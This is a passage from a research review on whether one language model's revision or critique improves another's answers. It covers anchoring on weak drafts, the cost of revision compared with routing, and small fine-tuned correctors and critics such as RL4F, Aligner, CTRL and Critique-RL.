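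Surprisingly, an empty function stub raised a model's score by 43 pp. Ning and colleagues suggest that when the reviser is given something that looks like code, it treats the task as completing a submission rather than open-ended solving, and so takes more care to read the input and produce a program that runs. They also tested whether the stub helped by giving away the required function name. Scores fell by less than 1 pp with a fully generic stub, which ruled out that explanation.

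Another possibility is that the direct prompt made capable models fail for reasons that had little to do with the algorithm. Pair 1 included 197 problems that Gemini Flash Lite solved alone and that GPT-5-mini failed when asked directly but solved with either kind of draft, so they were evidently within GPT-5-mini's ability. Xiang and colleagues describe a GPT-5.5 draft that failed only because formatting marks around the code kept the test program from reading it. Claude corrected it by removing the marks. Ning and colleagues did not test a direct prompt that asked for the same care as the review prompt, so they can't separate the value of the stub from the value of the instructions.

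The scaffold effect doesn't require a first model. GPT-5-mini scored 87.0% in a single call with the empty stub and 83.9% after reading another model's work. Gemini Flash scored 86.0% and 78.1%. So the code results also favour giving the task to the stronger model, if the prompt is good.

### Anchoring on a weak draft

Ning and colleagues attribute the harm to anchoring, which Verma had observed in small models retrying their own programs. A draft program already uses particular functions, data structures and ways of reading the input, and the reviser edits within that structure when it would have done better to start again. In one of their examples, the reviser failed because it kept the draft's fragile input handling. A strong reviser can more easily discard a multiple-choice draft, which contains only a letter and two short reasons.

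The paper's counts fit this account. In Pair 1, the reviser solved 76 problems with the empty stub but not with the real draft, and the draft was wrong on 66 of them. In Pair 2, the draft was wrong on 125 of 127 such problems. The reviser mostly failed to fix broken programs and rarely spoiled working ones.

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, ran a much larger test of the same question. They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters in 48 pairs, with each model revising the other's answers in mathematics, general knowledge, code or reasoning. Only 9 of the 96 combinations scored higher than the stronger model did alone. When the stronger model revised the weaker model's answers, the results were on average 7.6 points better than the weaker model's originals but 3.1 points worse than the stronger model's own answers. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's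 revisions raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 33.2 points, but the result was still 6.4 points below Qwen3-8B's accuracy alone.

One of their examples shows how this happens. The task is to count the numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes from 2 to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B got 11 on its own. But when it reviewed Llama's solution, it correctly wrote that the primes run up to 31, then copied Llama's list, which stopped at 29, and answered 10.

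When the stronger model alone got a question right and the generator got it wrong, the revised answer was right only 40% of the time. To check whether a second pass caused the problem, Zhang and Shrestha had models review their own answers to some of the mathematics and knowledge questions. The models kept over 90% of their right answers to questions the generator got wrong, so most of the loss must come from reading the other model's answer. Telling the reviser to commit to an answer before using the draft did not help, perhaps because the draft was already in the prompt.

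Zhang and Shrestha also found losses on multiple-choice questions, where Ning and colleagues found no significant effect. The two results are compatible because the average loss on general-knowledge questions was 1.7 points, too small to detect with the number of questions Ning and colleagues used. On code, the stronger reviser scored 3.5 points below its solo score, and there was no sign of a large scaffold effect. Zhang and Shrestha used different programming problems and prompts, but their result is a reason not to expect an empty stub to add 26 or 43 points elsewhere.

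A wrong draft can lower a reviser's accuracy even when the reviser knows the draft is wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models wrong solutions, mostly by other models, and asked them to check each solution before writing a new one. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%, and it still fell on most of the tests when the prompt said the draft was incorrect. In a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four numbers, the new attempts resembled the wrong draft in structure more than attempts from scratch did. The longer prompt alone probably doesn't explain the drop, at least in small coding models, because Verma found no measurable effect from adding solved examples of other tasks.

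Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when they see a wrong draft. On the harder questions of a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 19%, while GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. Extended reasoning also helps in some cases. With it on, Zhang and Shrestha's Qwen3-8B kept 93% of its right answers when it reviewed the weaker Llama model, up from 77%, but it still finished about 3 points below its solo score. Models have improved since, so the losses may now be smaller, but a reviser can match its own direct answer only if the draft doesn't anchor it at all.

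### When the weaker model revises

Ning and colleagues also swapped the roles, having the weaker model in each pair revise the stronger one's drafts. The re-solving effect became negative, because the reviser was the worse solver, and the content effect became positive. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 30.8% with an empty draft and 57.6% with Gemini Flash's drafts, a content effect of 26.8 pp. The content effect was significant in five of the six comparisons, ranging from 3.2 pp for Pair 1 on LiveCodeBench to the 26.8 pp on GPQA.

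The exception was Pair 1 on HLE, where the content effect was 2.9 pp and not significant. GPT-5-mini, now the generator, got only 18.0% of those questions right, so it had few correct answers to pass on. Ning and colleagues take this to mean that drafts must reach some quality threshold before they help a weaker reviser. They may be right, but the real draft gained 47 questions and lost 34, which could also reflect a small positive effect in a test of this size.

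The weak reviser did better with strong drafts than it would have done without them, but adding it still wasn't useful. All four multiple-choice scores fell after revision. For example, GPT-4o-mini lowered the accuracy of Gemini Flash's GPQA drafts from 89.9% to 57.6%. On LiveCodeBench, revision raised the scores by 5.1 and 7.9 percentage points, but only to 64.6% and 51.6%, far below what the stronger models achieved with an empty stub.

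### Revision, routing or advice

The usual alternative to correction is routing, which means choosing one model for each question before any model has answered. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) also covers cascading, which means trying models in turn and stopping when an answer seems good enough.

If the reviser writes a complete answer, revision normally costs more than asking the reviser directly, because the draft and the reviser's reading of it add to the cost. Revision is therefore worth paying for only if it is more accurate. Zhang and Shrestha estimated its cost by multiplying each model's size by the number of tokens it read and wrote. When the stronger model was the reviser, revision cost 2.8 times as much as using that model alone and scored lower. In some of their pairs the weaker model was also the larger one, so a small, cheap generator would reduce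 this multiple, but not below one unless it also shortened the reviser's work. Revision can also be slower. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs took 112 seconds per task, compared with 86 for Claude alone.

Someone willing to pay for two calls can get more from two independent answers than from a draft and a revision. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small classifier to choose between the answers, using signals such as each model's confidence in its words. This cost 1.9 times as much as the stronger model alone and was 1.2 points more accurate. Choosing perfectly would have added about 7.5 points, so the weaker model's answers contain information that revision mostly fails to use. The classifier needs training questions with known answers, and a simpler rule that took the more confident answer did worse than the stronger model alone.

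Routing is hard because it requires predicting which questions need the expensive model. In *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026), the ideal rule is to use the strong model when its expected improvement over the best weak answer exceeds a threshold set by the budget. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that even the best fell 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points short of a router that always picked a model with the right answer. The methods had mostly learned which models are better overall. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, found that several recent routers, including a commercial one, did not reliably beat the single best model or save money without losing accuracy. These results count against elaborate routers, but not against simply sending everything to the stronger model, which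 requires no prediction.

A cascade can be cheaper if there is a reliable way to detect failures, such as a good test suite. Suppose a call to the weak model costs 1 cent, a call to the strong one costs 5 cents, and the weak model solves 60% of the tasks. Using the strong model for everything costs 5 cents per task, and having it revise every draft costs at least 6. Running the weak model first and sending only its failures to the strong one costs an average of 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 cents per task. The evidence on anchoring suggests that the strong model should get the task without the failed program, at least by default.

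It is less certain how far these findings apply to written critique. Ning and colleagues tested two pairs of models with one round of revision, and the reviser rewrote the answer without producing a separate critique. If a strong critic only advises and the generator writes the revision, the result also depends on how well the generator uses the feedback. The critic could still solve the task again and include its answer in the critique. A test for this would vary the critique instead of the draft, for example by giving the generator a critique written for another problem.

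Advice may also be cheaper than a full answer. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), an announcement from the company that develops Claude, describes a tool that lets a cheaper model consult Claude Opus during a task. Opus typically writes 400 to 700 tokens of guidance, and the cheaper model does the rest. On software-engineering tasks in nine programming languages, Claude Sonnet scored 2.7 percentage points higher with Opus's advice than alone, at 11.9% lower cost per task. On a web-research test, the advice raised the score of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, from 19.7% to 41.2%. Haiku with advice scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone but cost 85% less.

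The Sonnet comparison didn't isolate the effect of the advice. Sonnet used extended thinking when it worked alone but not when it had an advisor, and only the advised version had Anthropic's recommended coding prompt. Some of the saving may therefore come from the reduced thinking, and some of the higher score from the prompt. Beating Sonnet alone also doesn't show that using an advisor is better than having Opus do the whole task. Anthropic recommends that developers run Sonnet alone, Sonnet with the advisor and Opus alone on their own tasks before choosing.

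## Small fine-tuned models that correct large ones: RL4F and Aligner

A strong model that revises a weaker model's work could often have done the task itself. A corrector a hundred times smaller than the generator is less likely to have that ability, so if it improves the larger model's output, that would be better evidence that correction works. But the small model needs some advantage over the large one. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups gave it one by fine-tuning the small model and leaving the large one unchanged.

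They also had a practical reason to add a second model. Companies such as OpenAI offered their largest models only through an API, which lets outside programs send text and receive a reply, so outside researchers couldn't freely retrain those models.

### Learning from worse and better outputs

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained correctors with a method that needs an automatic way to score outputs, such as checking whether a program prints the right answer. Training has four steps:

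1. The generator writes many outputs for each training prompt, and a program scores them.
2. The program pairs outputs to the same prompt whenever one scores higher than the other.
3. The corrector learns to turn the worse output of a pair into the better one.
4. The corrector's own rewrites join the pool, and the process repeats.

Some pairs are more useful for training than others. The probability of choosing a pair with worse output y and better output y′ is proportional to

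exp(α·[v(y′) − v(y)] + β·s(y, y′)),

where v is the score and s measures how similar the two outputs are. A larger α favours big improvements, and a larger β favours small edits. With both terms, the corrector learns to fix the error and keep the rest of the draft. For example, one problem asks how many hours Jennifer spends grooming two dogs for 20 minutes each, every day for 30 days. The generator's program computed the time in minutes, and the corrector added a line dividing by 60.

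The corrector for mathematics was GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters. GPT-3, with about 175 billion, wrote some of the drafts. The corrector raised the accuracy of GPT-3's instruction-following version from 36.8% to 45.0% on GSM8K, and from 84.9% to 90.9% on a mixture of easier arithmetic problems. The corrector had trained only on a small model's drafts, and training it on GPT-3's drafts instead added another one or two points.

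For these results, Welleck and colleagues sent the corrector only the wrong drafts, but a real user would not know which drafts were wrong. In their tests on GPT-Neo's own GSM8K drafts, accuracy was 24.2% when the corrector revised only the wrong drafts. It was 21.3% when the corrector revised all of them, because it broke some that were right. Only 8.6% of the drafts were right to begin with, so the corrector broke about 35% of the right ones. At that rate, correcting all of GPT-3's drafts would have lowered its accuracy from 36.8% to about 32%. The corrector may have broken a smaller share of GPT-3's right answers, but Welleck and colleagues do not report that rate.

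The experiments on offensive language are more realistic because the corrector rewrote every output. It reduced the toxicity score of the same GPT-3 version from 0.275 to 0.023. However, the classifier that measured toxicity also supplied the training scores, so the corrector may have partly learned that classifier's quirks.

### A critic trained on artificial errors

In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) trained a critic instead of a corrector. Human critiques are expensive, so they generated errors by taking the correct equation for a word problem and changing a number, or changing or removing an operator. They paired each faulty equation with a standard sentence describing the error, such as one stating that the operator in the first step is incorrect. A T5-base model with 220 million parameters learned to produce the right sentence for each faulty equation, and to give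 no hint when the equation was correct.

The critic raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67.1% to 70.6% on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, and from 63.5% to 66.2% on GSM8K. ChatGPT gained 3.2 and 1.8 pp on the same two sets. When the two models criticised their own answers using Self-Refine, they gained at most 0.6 pp. Self-consistency, a vote among several answers, was a stronger baseline. The critic beat it by about 1 pp or less in three of the four comparisons and lost by 0.2 pp in the other. Adding the critic to self-consistency raised accuracy by a further 1.7 to 2.6 pp.

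Whether it made sense to correct GPT-3.5 depended on the task. On an artificial logic task, the critic raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5's conclusions from 40.6% to only 42.1%. A model of the critic's size, fine-tuned to do the task itself, scored 94.1%, so replacing GPT-3.5 would have been better than correcting it. The case for a small critic is stronger on the word problems. The critic helped GPT-3.5 there even though a fine-tuned model of the critic's size wrote the right equation for only 34.1% of the SVAMP problems, compared with 64.1% for GPT-3.5.

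The trained critic also produced the expected feedback more often than GPT-3.5 did when prompted with a few examples. It matched the reference sentence in 69.5% of mathematics cases, compared with 63.5% for GPT-3.5, and in 95.5% of logic cases, compared with 34.5%. But the measure required an exact match, which favours a model trained on the standard sentences, so these results don't show that the small critic understood the errors better.

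### RL4F: rewarding the critic for the revision

The REFINER critic learned to describe errors, but it was not trained on whether GPT-3.5 could use the descriptions. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) included the quality of the revision in the critic's training. Their critic was T5-large, with 770 million parameters. They left the reviser, a version of GPT-3 more than 200 times larger, unchanged.

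They first trained the critic to imitate example critiques. This supervised stage taught it what a critique looks like, but not which critiques help GPT-3. The second stage used reinforcement learning:

1. The critic reads the task and a first output, and writes a critique.
2. GPT-3 reads all three and writes a revision.
3. A program compares the revision with a reference answer and gives the critic a reward.
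4. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes highly rewarded critiques more likely. A penalty discourages the critic from moving too far from what it learned in the supervised stage.

The critic therefore needs only tasks with reference answers in the second stage, not example critiques. But GPT-3 has to write a revision for every critique the critic generates. Several later critics learn from the same kind of reward.

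Akyürek and colleagues tested three tasks. In the planning task, GPT-3 repaired a list of steps for an everyday goal, such as putting soap in a dishwasher. This task had only 253 training examples. The summarising task, in which GPT-3 revised answers to questions about a passage, had about 14,000. In the sorting task, GPT-3 put 3 to 12 words into alphabetical order. For this task, they generated 40,000 examples for the supervised stage and another 10,000 for reinforcement learning.

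The reward for plans and summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a human reference. For sorting, it was how close the revised list was to the correct one. The table gives ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in single words from 0 to 100, and the share of lists sorted perfectly.

| Source of the critique | Planning (ROUGE-1) | Summarising (ROUGE-1) | Sorting (exact match) |
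|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to improve the answer | 15.8 | 54.3 | 65.9% |
| Stored critiques of similar cases (MemPrompt) | 16.9 | 48.8 | 57.8% |
| Critic after supervised training only | 19.4 | 53.2 | 38.9% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning (RL4F) | 22.1 | 55.1 | 66.1% |
| Reference critiques | 40.7 | 58.3 | 75.9% |

Reinforcement learning improved the critic on all three tasks. The planning gain of 2.7 points exceeds the standard deviation across training runs, which was 1.4 points for the supervised critic and 0.5 for RL4F. The reference critiques did far better still, but the comparison favors them because human critiques in the planning task often name the missing step, for example that musical chairs requires music, leaving GPT-3 little to work out.

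Sorting is the most direct test of correcting a large model, because GPT-3 wrote the first lists itself, while the faulty plans and the summaries came with the datasets. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly before any critique, and RL4F raised this to 66.1%. But a fixed instruction telling GPT-3 to improve its answer gave 65.9%, only two fewer lists out of a thousand. When the researchers repeated the process, RL4F corrected up to seven more lists, while the fixed instruction corrected no more and occasionally scrambled a correct one.

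The supervised critic lowered accuracy on the sorting task by 24.8 pp, so it must have caused GPT-3 to break at least 39% of the lists GPT-3 had sorted correctly. The critic was trained on artificial errors that did not resemble GPT-3's own, and it often objected to words that were in the right place. Reinforcement learning removed most of this harm, because a critique that spoils a correct list earns a lower reward. GPT-3 was an even worse critic of its own lists than the supervised critic was. When it wrote critiques from a few examples, accuracy fell to 21.6%.

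GPT-3 did not always apply the feedback, which also limited the results. Even with a correct description of the error, it produced a perfect list only 75.9% of the time. In one case, it had replaced "unjust" with "injustice". The RL4F critic identified the substitution, but GPT-3 returned the same list.

Kamoi and colleagues point out that ROUGE is a weak reward for summaries. It measures shared wording, so a factual error that changes one name barely lowers the score. The trained critic's comments on summaries were often repetitive or merely stated that the answer was wrong. Its critiques of plans and sorted lists were nearly always grammatical.

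### Aligner: correcting style and safety

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) returned to direct rewriting in *Aligner* and used it for the broader task of making a chatbot's answers more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each one, without further training, to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The training data contained about 50,000 triples of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. Various open models wrote the original answers. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators about 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat about 7%. The researchers kept an original answer if it already met their principles.

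The corrector learns by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the original answer added to the input. If μ(c | a, q) is the probability that the corrector gives to the corrected answer, the loss is

loss = −average of log μ(c | a, q).

Ji and colleagues justify this loss by considering the generator and corrector as one system. The system can reach c through many different first answers, so its total probability of producing c is at least the probability of the route through a:

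P(c | q) ≥ μ(c | a, q) · π(a | q),

where π(a | q) is the generator's probability of writing a. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log P(c | q) ≤ −log μ(c | a, q) − log π(a | q).

The last term depends only on the generator, which does not change. Lowering the corrector's loss therefore lowers an upper limit on the loss of the whole system, without access to the generator's weights.

Before this training, the corrector goes through a warm-up stage in which the target is the original answer. It first learns to leave answers alone, then learns when to change them. Warm-up improved the final results, though Ji and colleagues found it hard to determine how much warm-up was best. The stage makes sense because a corrector that can't copy reliably will damage good answers.

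The corrector could edit to varying degrees, and the researchers found a direction in its internal activity that controlled how much it edited. Adding more or less of this direction changed how far the output departed from the original, almost linearly.

### What Aligner's percentages measure

Most of Aligner's results are win rates minus loss rates. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each corrected answer with the original, and the researchers calculated

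(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties) × 100%.

If the corrected answer is better on 45 of 100 questions, worse on 17 and equally good on 38, the result is +28%. The measure ignores the size of each improvement, so this doesn't mean that the answers are 28% better. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

| Quality judged (test set) | Aligner-2B | Aligner-7B | Aligner-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogue) | +26.0% | +27.7% | +42.6% |
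| Reasoning (DialogSum) | +2.3% | +6.2% | +9.7% |
| Helpfulness (BeaverTails) | +8.0% | +18.6% | +33.9% |
| Helpfulness (HarmfulQA) | +12.5% | +16.3% | +25.1% |
| Harmlessness (BeaverTails) | +28.6% | +25.8% | +25.1% |
| Harmlessness (HarmfulQA) | +29.2% | +28.0% | +20.1% |
| Reliability (TruthfulQA) | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |

On TruthfulQA, an 817-question test of common misconceptions, the losses amount to about two to ten questions. They are too small to show that Aligner makes GPT-4 less truthful, but they give no sign that it helps.

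The paper's abstract reports an average helpfulness gain of 68.9% for Aligner-7B across the 11 models, while the main text reports 21.9%. The higher figure is the average of the gains in empathy (82.5%) and reasoning (55.2%). The lower figure is the average of the helpfulness gains on BeaverTails (27.6%) and HarmfulQA (16.1%). It is the better summary of helpfulness because it comes from the tests in which judges rated helpfulness itself.

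The averages also include some losses. On HarmfulQA, Aligner-7B made the answers of three models less helpful, by 1.0% for Vicuna-33B, 5.7% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 6.6% for Llama2-70B-Chat.

Much of GPT-4's gain probably comes from how briefly it refused requests. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA consist largely of harmful questions, and GPT-4 often declined them in one sentence. When asked for brothels in Tokyo, for example, it said only that it couldn't assist. Aligner-13B also declined, but added a warning and suggested going to local events to meet people. Aligner made GPT-4's answers about 60% longer on average. Judges may prefer longer answers, but length can't explain all the results, since Aligner shortened the Llama 2 models' answers and still improved most of their scores. On AlpacaEval, a test that adjusts for length, Aligner-2B raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%.

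Using GPT-4 as a judge is also somewhat circular, because it wrote many of the training corrections. However, human ratings of Aligner-2B were similar. For GPT-4's answers, human judges gave +14.0% for helpfulness and +25.4% for harmlessness, compared with +12.5% and +29.2% from the GPT-4 judge.

Aligner could make GPT-4's answers fuller and safer, but it helped much less on tests with checkable answers. Aligner-7B improved GPT-4's results by 1.9% on HumanEval (programming exercises), 0.7% on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), and 0.1% on MATH (school math competition problems). Llama2-7B-Chat, by contrast, gained 12.8% on MATH.

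When Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% when Aligner-7B corrected them. Aligner-7B improved harmlessness more, by 26.9% compared with 15.3%.

### Using the corrections to train a larger model

Running a corrector on every answer adds computation and delay. Ji and colleagues also used Aligner's corrections as training data, so that a larger model could learn from them once and then answer without the corrector. They presented this as a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one.

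They tried three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce the corrected answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teach it to prefer a corrected answer to the original. In this experiment, Aligner's corrections replaced human preferences. The figures are again wins minus losses, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

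| Model trained | Corrector | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | SFT | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | SFT | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
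| Alpaca2-70B | Aligner-13B | SFT | +8.2% | +61.6% |

SFT made the models safer and more helpful in every case. RLHF and DPO made them much safer but often less helpful, because the models gave cautious answers with little information.

The results are weaker evidence than they appear that a small model can supervise a large one. The Alpaca models had received no dedicated safety training, so there was a lot of room to make them more harmless. Even the 13B and 70B models were trained on corrections of Alpaca-7B's answers rather than their own. GPT-4 also wrote many of the corrections Aligner had learned from, so some of the large models' improvement came indirectly from GPT-4.

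### Stream Aligner: correction one sentence at a time

Aligner starts only after the large model has finished its answer. An early mistake may already have spoiled everything after it, and a small corrector may be unable to redo the rest. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects each sentence as the large model produces it. The large model then continues from the corrected sentence, so it does more of the remaining work. Aligner also took ten times as long as Stream Aligner to show the user the first word.

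After seven rounds of correction by a 2-billion-parameter model, Llama2-70B-Chat gained 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. These figures depend heavily on when correction stops, as the change in harmlessness was −12.0% after six rounds and +20.0% after eight. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to unstable evaluation.

They compare these gains with 21.3% and 7.2% for the original Aligner. Ji and colleagues reported the same figures for Aligner-2B on HarmfulQA, but Lou and colleagues took their test questions from other collections, so the results are probably not directly comparable.

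The mathematics results are easier to interpret because each answer is either right or wrong. An 8-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on the easier levels of MATH by 3.5 percentage points, and a 70-billion-parameter corrector raised it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds. The corrector's size seems to matter little here, perhaps because the large model does most of the reasoning.

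### Where the small model's advantage comes from

All these small models received training that the large models did not. Welleck and colleagues' corrector was trained with access to the right answers, and the REFINER critic was trained on correct equations and labelled errors. RL4F used example critiques and reference answers, and Aligner used thousands of corrections by GPT-4 and human annotators. The large models received at most a handful of examples in their prompts. Kamoi and colleagues call this unfair fine-tuning because, under their fairness rule, the generator would get the same training.

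Some users can't train the generator. Someone with 50,000 corrected answers and only API access to GPT-4, for example, could use the data to train a small corrector instead. For that user, the comparison with an untrained generator is relevant, but it doesn't show that the small model recognises errors better than the large one, or that training a corrector is the best use of the data.

A user could store the data and add relevant examples to the prompt, which is roughly what MemPrompt does with past critiques. RL4F beat MemPrompt on most measures, but MemPrompt did better on two measures of planning. Akyürek and colleagues attribute those two results to seven test cases that nearly duplicated training examples. A user could also train the small model to do the whole task, which would have worked far better on REFINER's logic problems. Akyürek and colleagues did not try this for sorting,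 which a small model might well learn from 50,000 examples.

Correction still did well when researchers could fine-tune the generator instead. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned davinci, an older version of GPT-3, to sort words, and it got 55.3% of the lists right. This is a poor test, because the GPT-3 version that RL4F corrected had already scored 63.7% without fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues made a better comparison by fine-tuning Alpaca-7B on Aligner's training data with SFT, RLHF and DPO, then comparing those models' answers with the original model's answers after Aligner had corrected them. Judges found the corrected answers more helpful, by 23.1% against SFT, 24.4% against RLHF and 49.1% against DPO. On harmlessness, the corrected answers were level with SFT and DPO and 21.9% ahead of RLHF.

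Lou and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct lowered its accuracy by 0.5 percentage points with SFT and raised it by 0.3 with DPO, while Stream Aligner raised it by 5.8. So more data alone doesn't explain the gain from correction. But the corrected systems also ran a second model, and both generators were small. None of these studies compared a corrected GPT-4 with a GPT-4 fine-tuned on the same data.

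Access is still a problem with newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose weights are also closed. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small open models to write advice for both. The advice improved GPT-5.2's performance on a set of tax problems by 27.4% and reduced the steps Gemini 3 Pro took on software tasks by 24.6%. In tests of adapting GPT-5 to individual users' preferences, advisors scored 85–100%, compared with 40–60% for methods that search for a single fixed prompt. A small specialist suits this task because even a very capable model can't work out what a particular user likes without information about that user.

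## Critics trained on whether the revision improves

In RL4F, the critic's reward depended on the quality of GPT-3's revision. In 2025 and 2026, several groups refined this idea by comparing critiques of the same answer. They sample several critiques, have the generator revise the answer using each one, and reward the critiques that lead to the best revisions. This is simplest for code and mathematics, where a test or an answer key can score the revision. For writing, another model usually has to judge whether the new version is better.

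### Comparing critiques of the same answer

A typical training step goes as follows:

1. The generator answers a question.
2. The critic writes several critiques of that answer, often four or eight.
3. The generator revises the answer under each critique.
4. A test, an answer key or a judge model scores the revisions.
5. The training algorithm makes the critiques with above-average results more likely and the others less likely.

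Most of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for the last step. If critique i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose two of eight critiques of a program lead to revisions that pass its tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful critique has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

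All the critiques in a group share the same question, first answer and generator, so an easy question doesn't make a critique look good. If the generator would have improved its answer on a second pass anyway, all the rewards rise alike. But chance still affects the rewards, since a good revision sometimes follows a useless critique.

### A critic for code that can't run the tests

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for programming problems with a method they call CTRL. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and used an unchanged copy of it as the generator. The training set had 18,820 problems with unit tests.

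They began with supervised training. They ran each program, gave the model a hint based on the result, such as the input that failed, and had it write a critique without mentioning the hint. The critic then learned to write these critiques with no hint. In the second stage, they trained the critic with GRPO, sampling eight critiques per program and giving a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test. They had first tried PPO, the algorithm behind RL4F, but it relies on a second network to predict how good each critique is, and those predictions were unstable.

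The critic has no access to the tests when it is in use, so it has to judge for itself whether a program is right. In Olausson and colleagues' experiments, the tests protected working programs from revision, but this critic can cause a working program to be broken. The table shows its results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The recovery rate r is the paper's figure for programs that were fixed, divided by the share that were wrong at first. The disruption rate d is its figure for programs that were broken, divided by the share that were right at first.

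| Source of the critique | Programs that pass | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.7% | 5.3% | 26% |
| Critic after supervised training only | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |
| The same, up to five rounds | 16.2% | 10.0% | 11% |

Revisions guided by the trained critic repaired about as many programs as those guided by GPT-4o's critiques, but broke less than half as many working ones. Even so, a single round improves accuracy only if the generator fails on more than about 68% of the problems, the threshold given by d/(r + d). The critic helped here because the generator failed on 92% of them.

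The critic also helped a stronger generator on the same problems. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round and 25.5% after five. When GPT-4o criticised its own programs, it reached 21.0% after one round and was back at 20.6% after five. On LiveCodeBench, however, the trained critic helped GPT-4o less than the untrained Qwen model did, raising its pass rate from 32.3% to 33.4%, compared with 35.4% for the untrained model.

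The trained critic's feedback led to larger changes. On a scale where 1 means identical code, the average similarity between the first and revised programs was 0.31 with the trained critic and 0.48 when Qwen2.5-Coder criticised itself. The larger changes may have reduced the anchoring seen in other revisers, but they also led to more timeouts. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the first programs.

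One of the paper's sample critiques suggests a reason. The task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counted each kind quickly and added the two totals, so it counted some substrings twice. The critic identified the overlap but advised checking every substring with nested loops, although subtracting the duplicates would have been enough. The reward depended only on passing the tests, so training favored fast solutions only when slow ones failed.

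### Verdicts and advice

A critic needs to recognise whether an answer is wrong and to give advice that helps fix it. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding only the revision does not reliably teach both. Rewarding a 3-billion-parameter critic for a correct final answer made it too conservative. The generator changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but got little better at fixing wrong ones. A second reward gave 1 point for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one, which made the critic too aggressive and put more right answers at risk. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

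Their solution was to train the verdict first. In stage one, the critic earns a reward only for correctly stating whether the answer is right. In stage two, the reward is

(1 if the revision is correct) + β · (1 if the verdict is correct),

where β sets the weight of the verdict, and a penalty keeps the critic close to what it learned in stage one. The table gives the results when both generator and critic were versions of Qwen2.5-7B. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

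| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Supervised training only | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

These gains also depended on a generator that Xi and colleagues had fine-tuned on 12,000 examples of revision. In a test with the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, leaving out stage one lowered final accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, and leaving out stage two lowered it by 2.7 points.

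The researchers also compared the critic with other uses of training and computation. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the generator brought its accuracy on MATH to 49.8%, and a vote among twelve of its answers reached 56.8%. SCoRe, which trains a single model to correct itself, reached 56.5%. One answer, one critique and one revision reached 58.4%, only 1.6 points above the best alternative that needed no second model.

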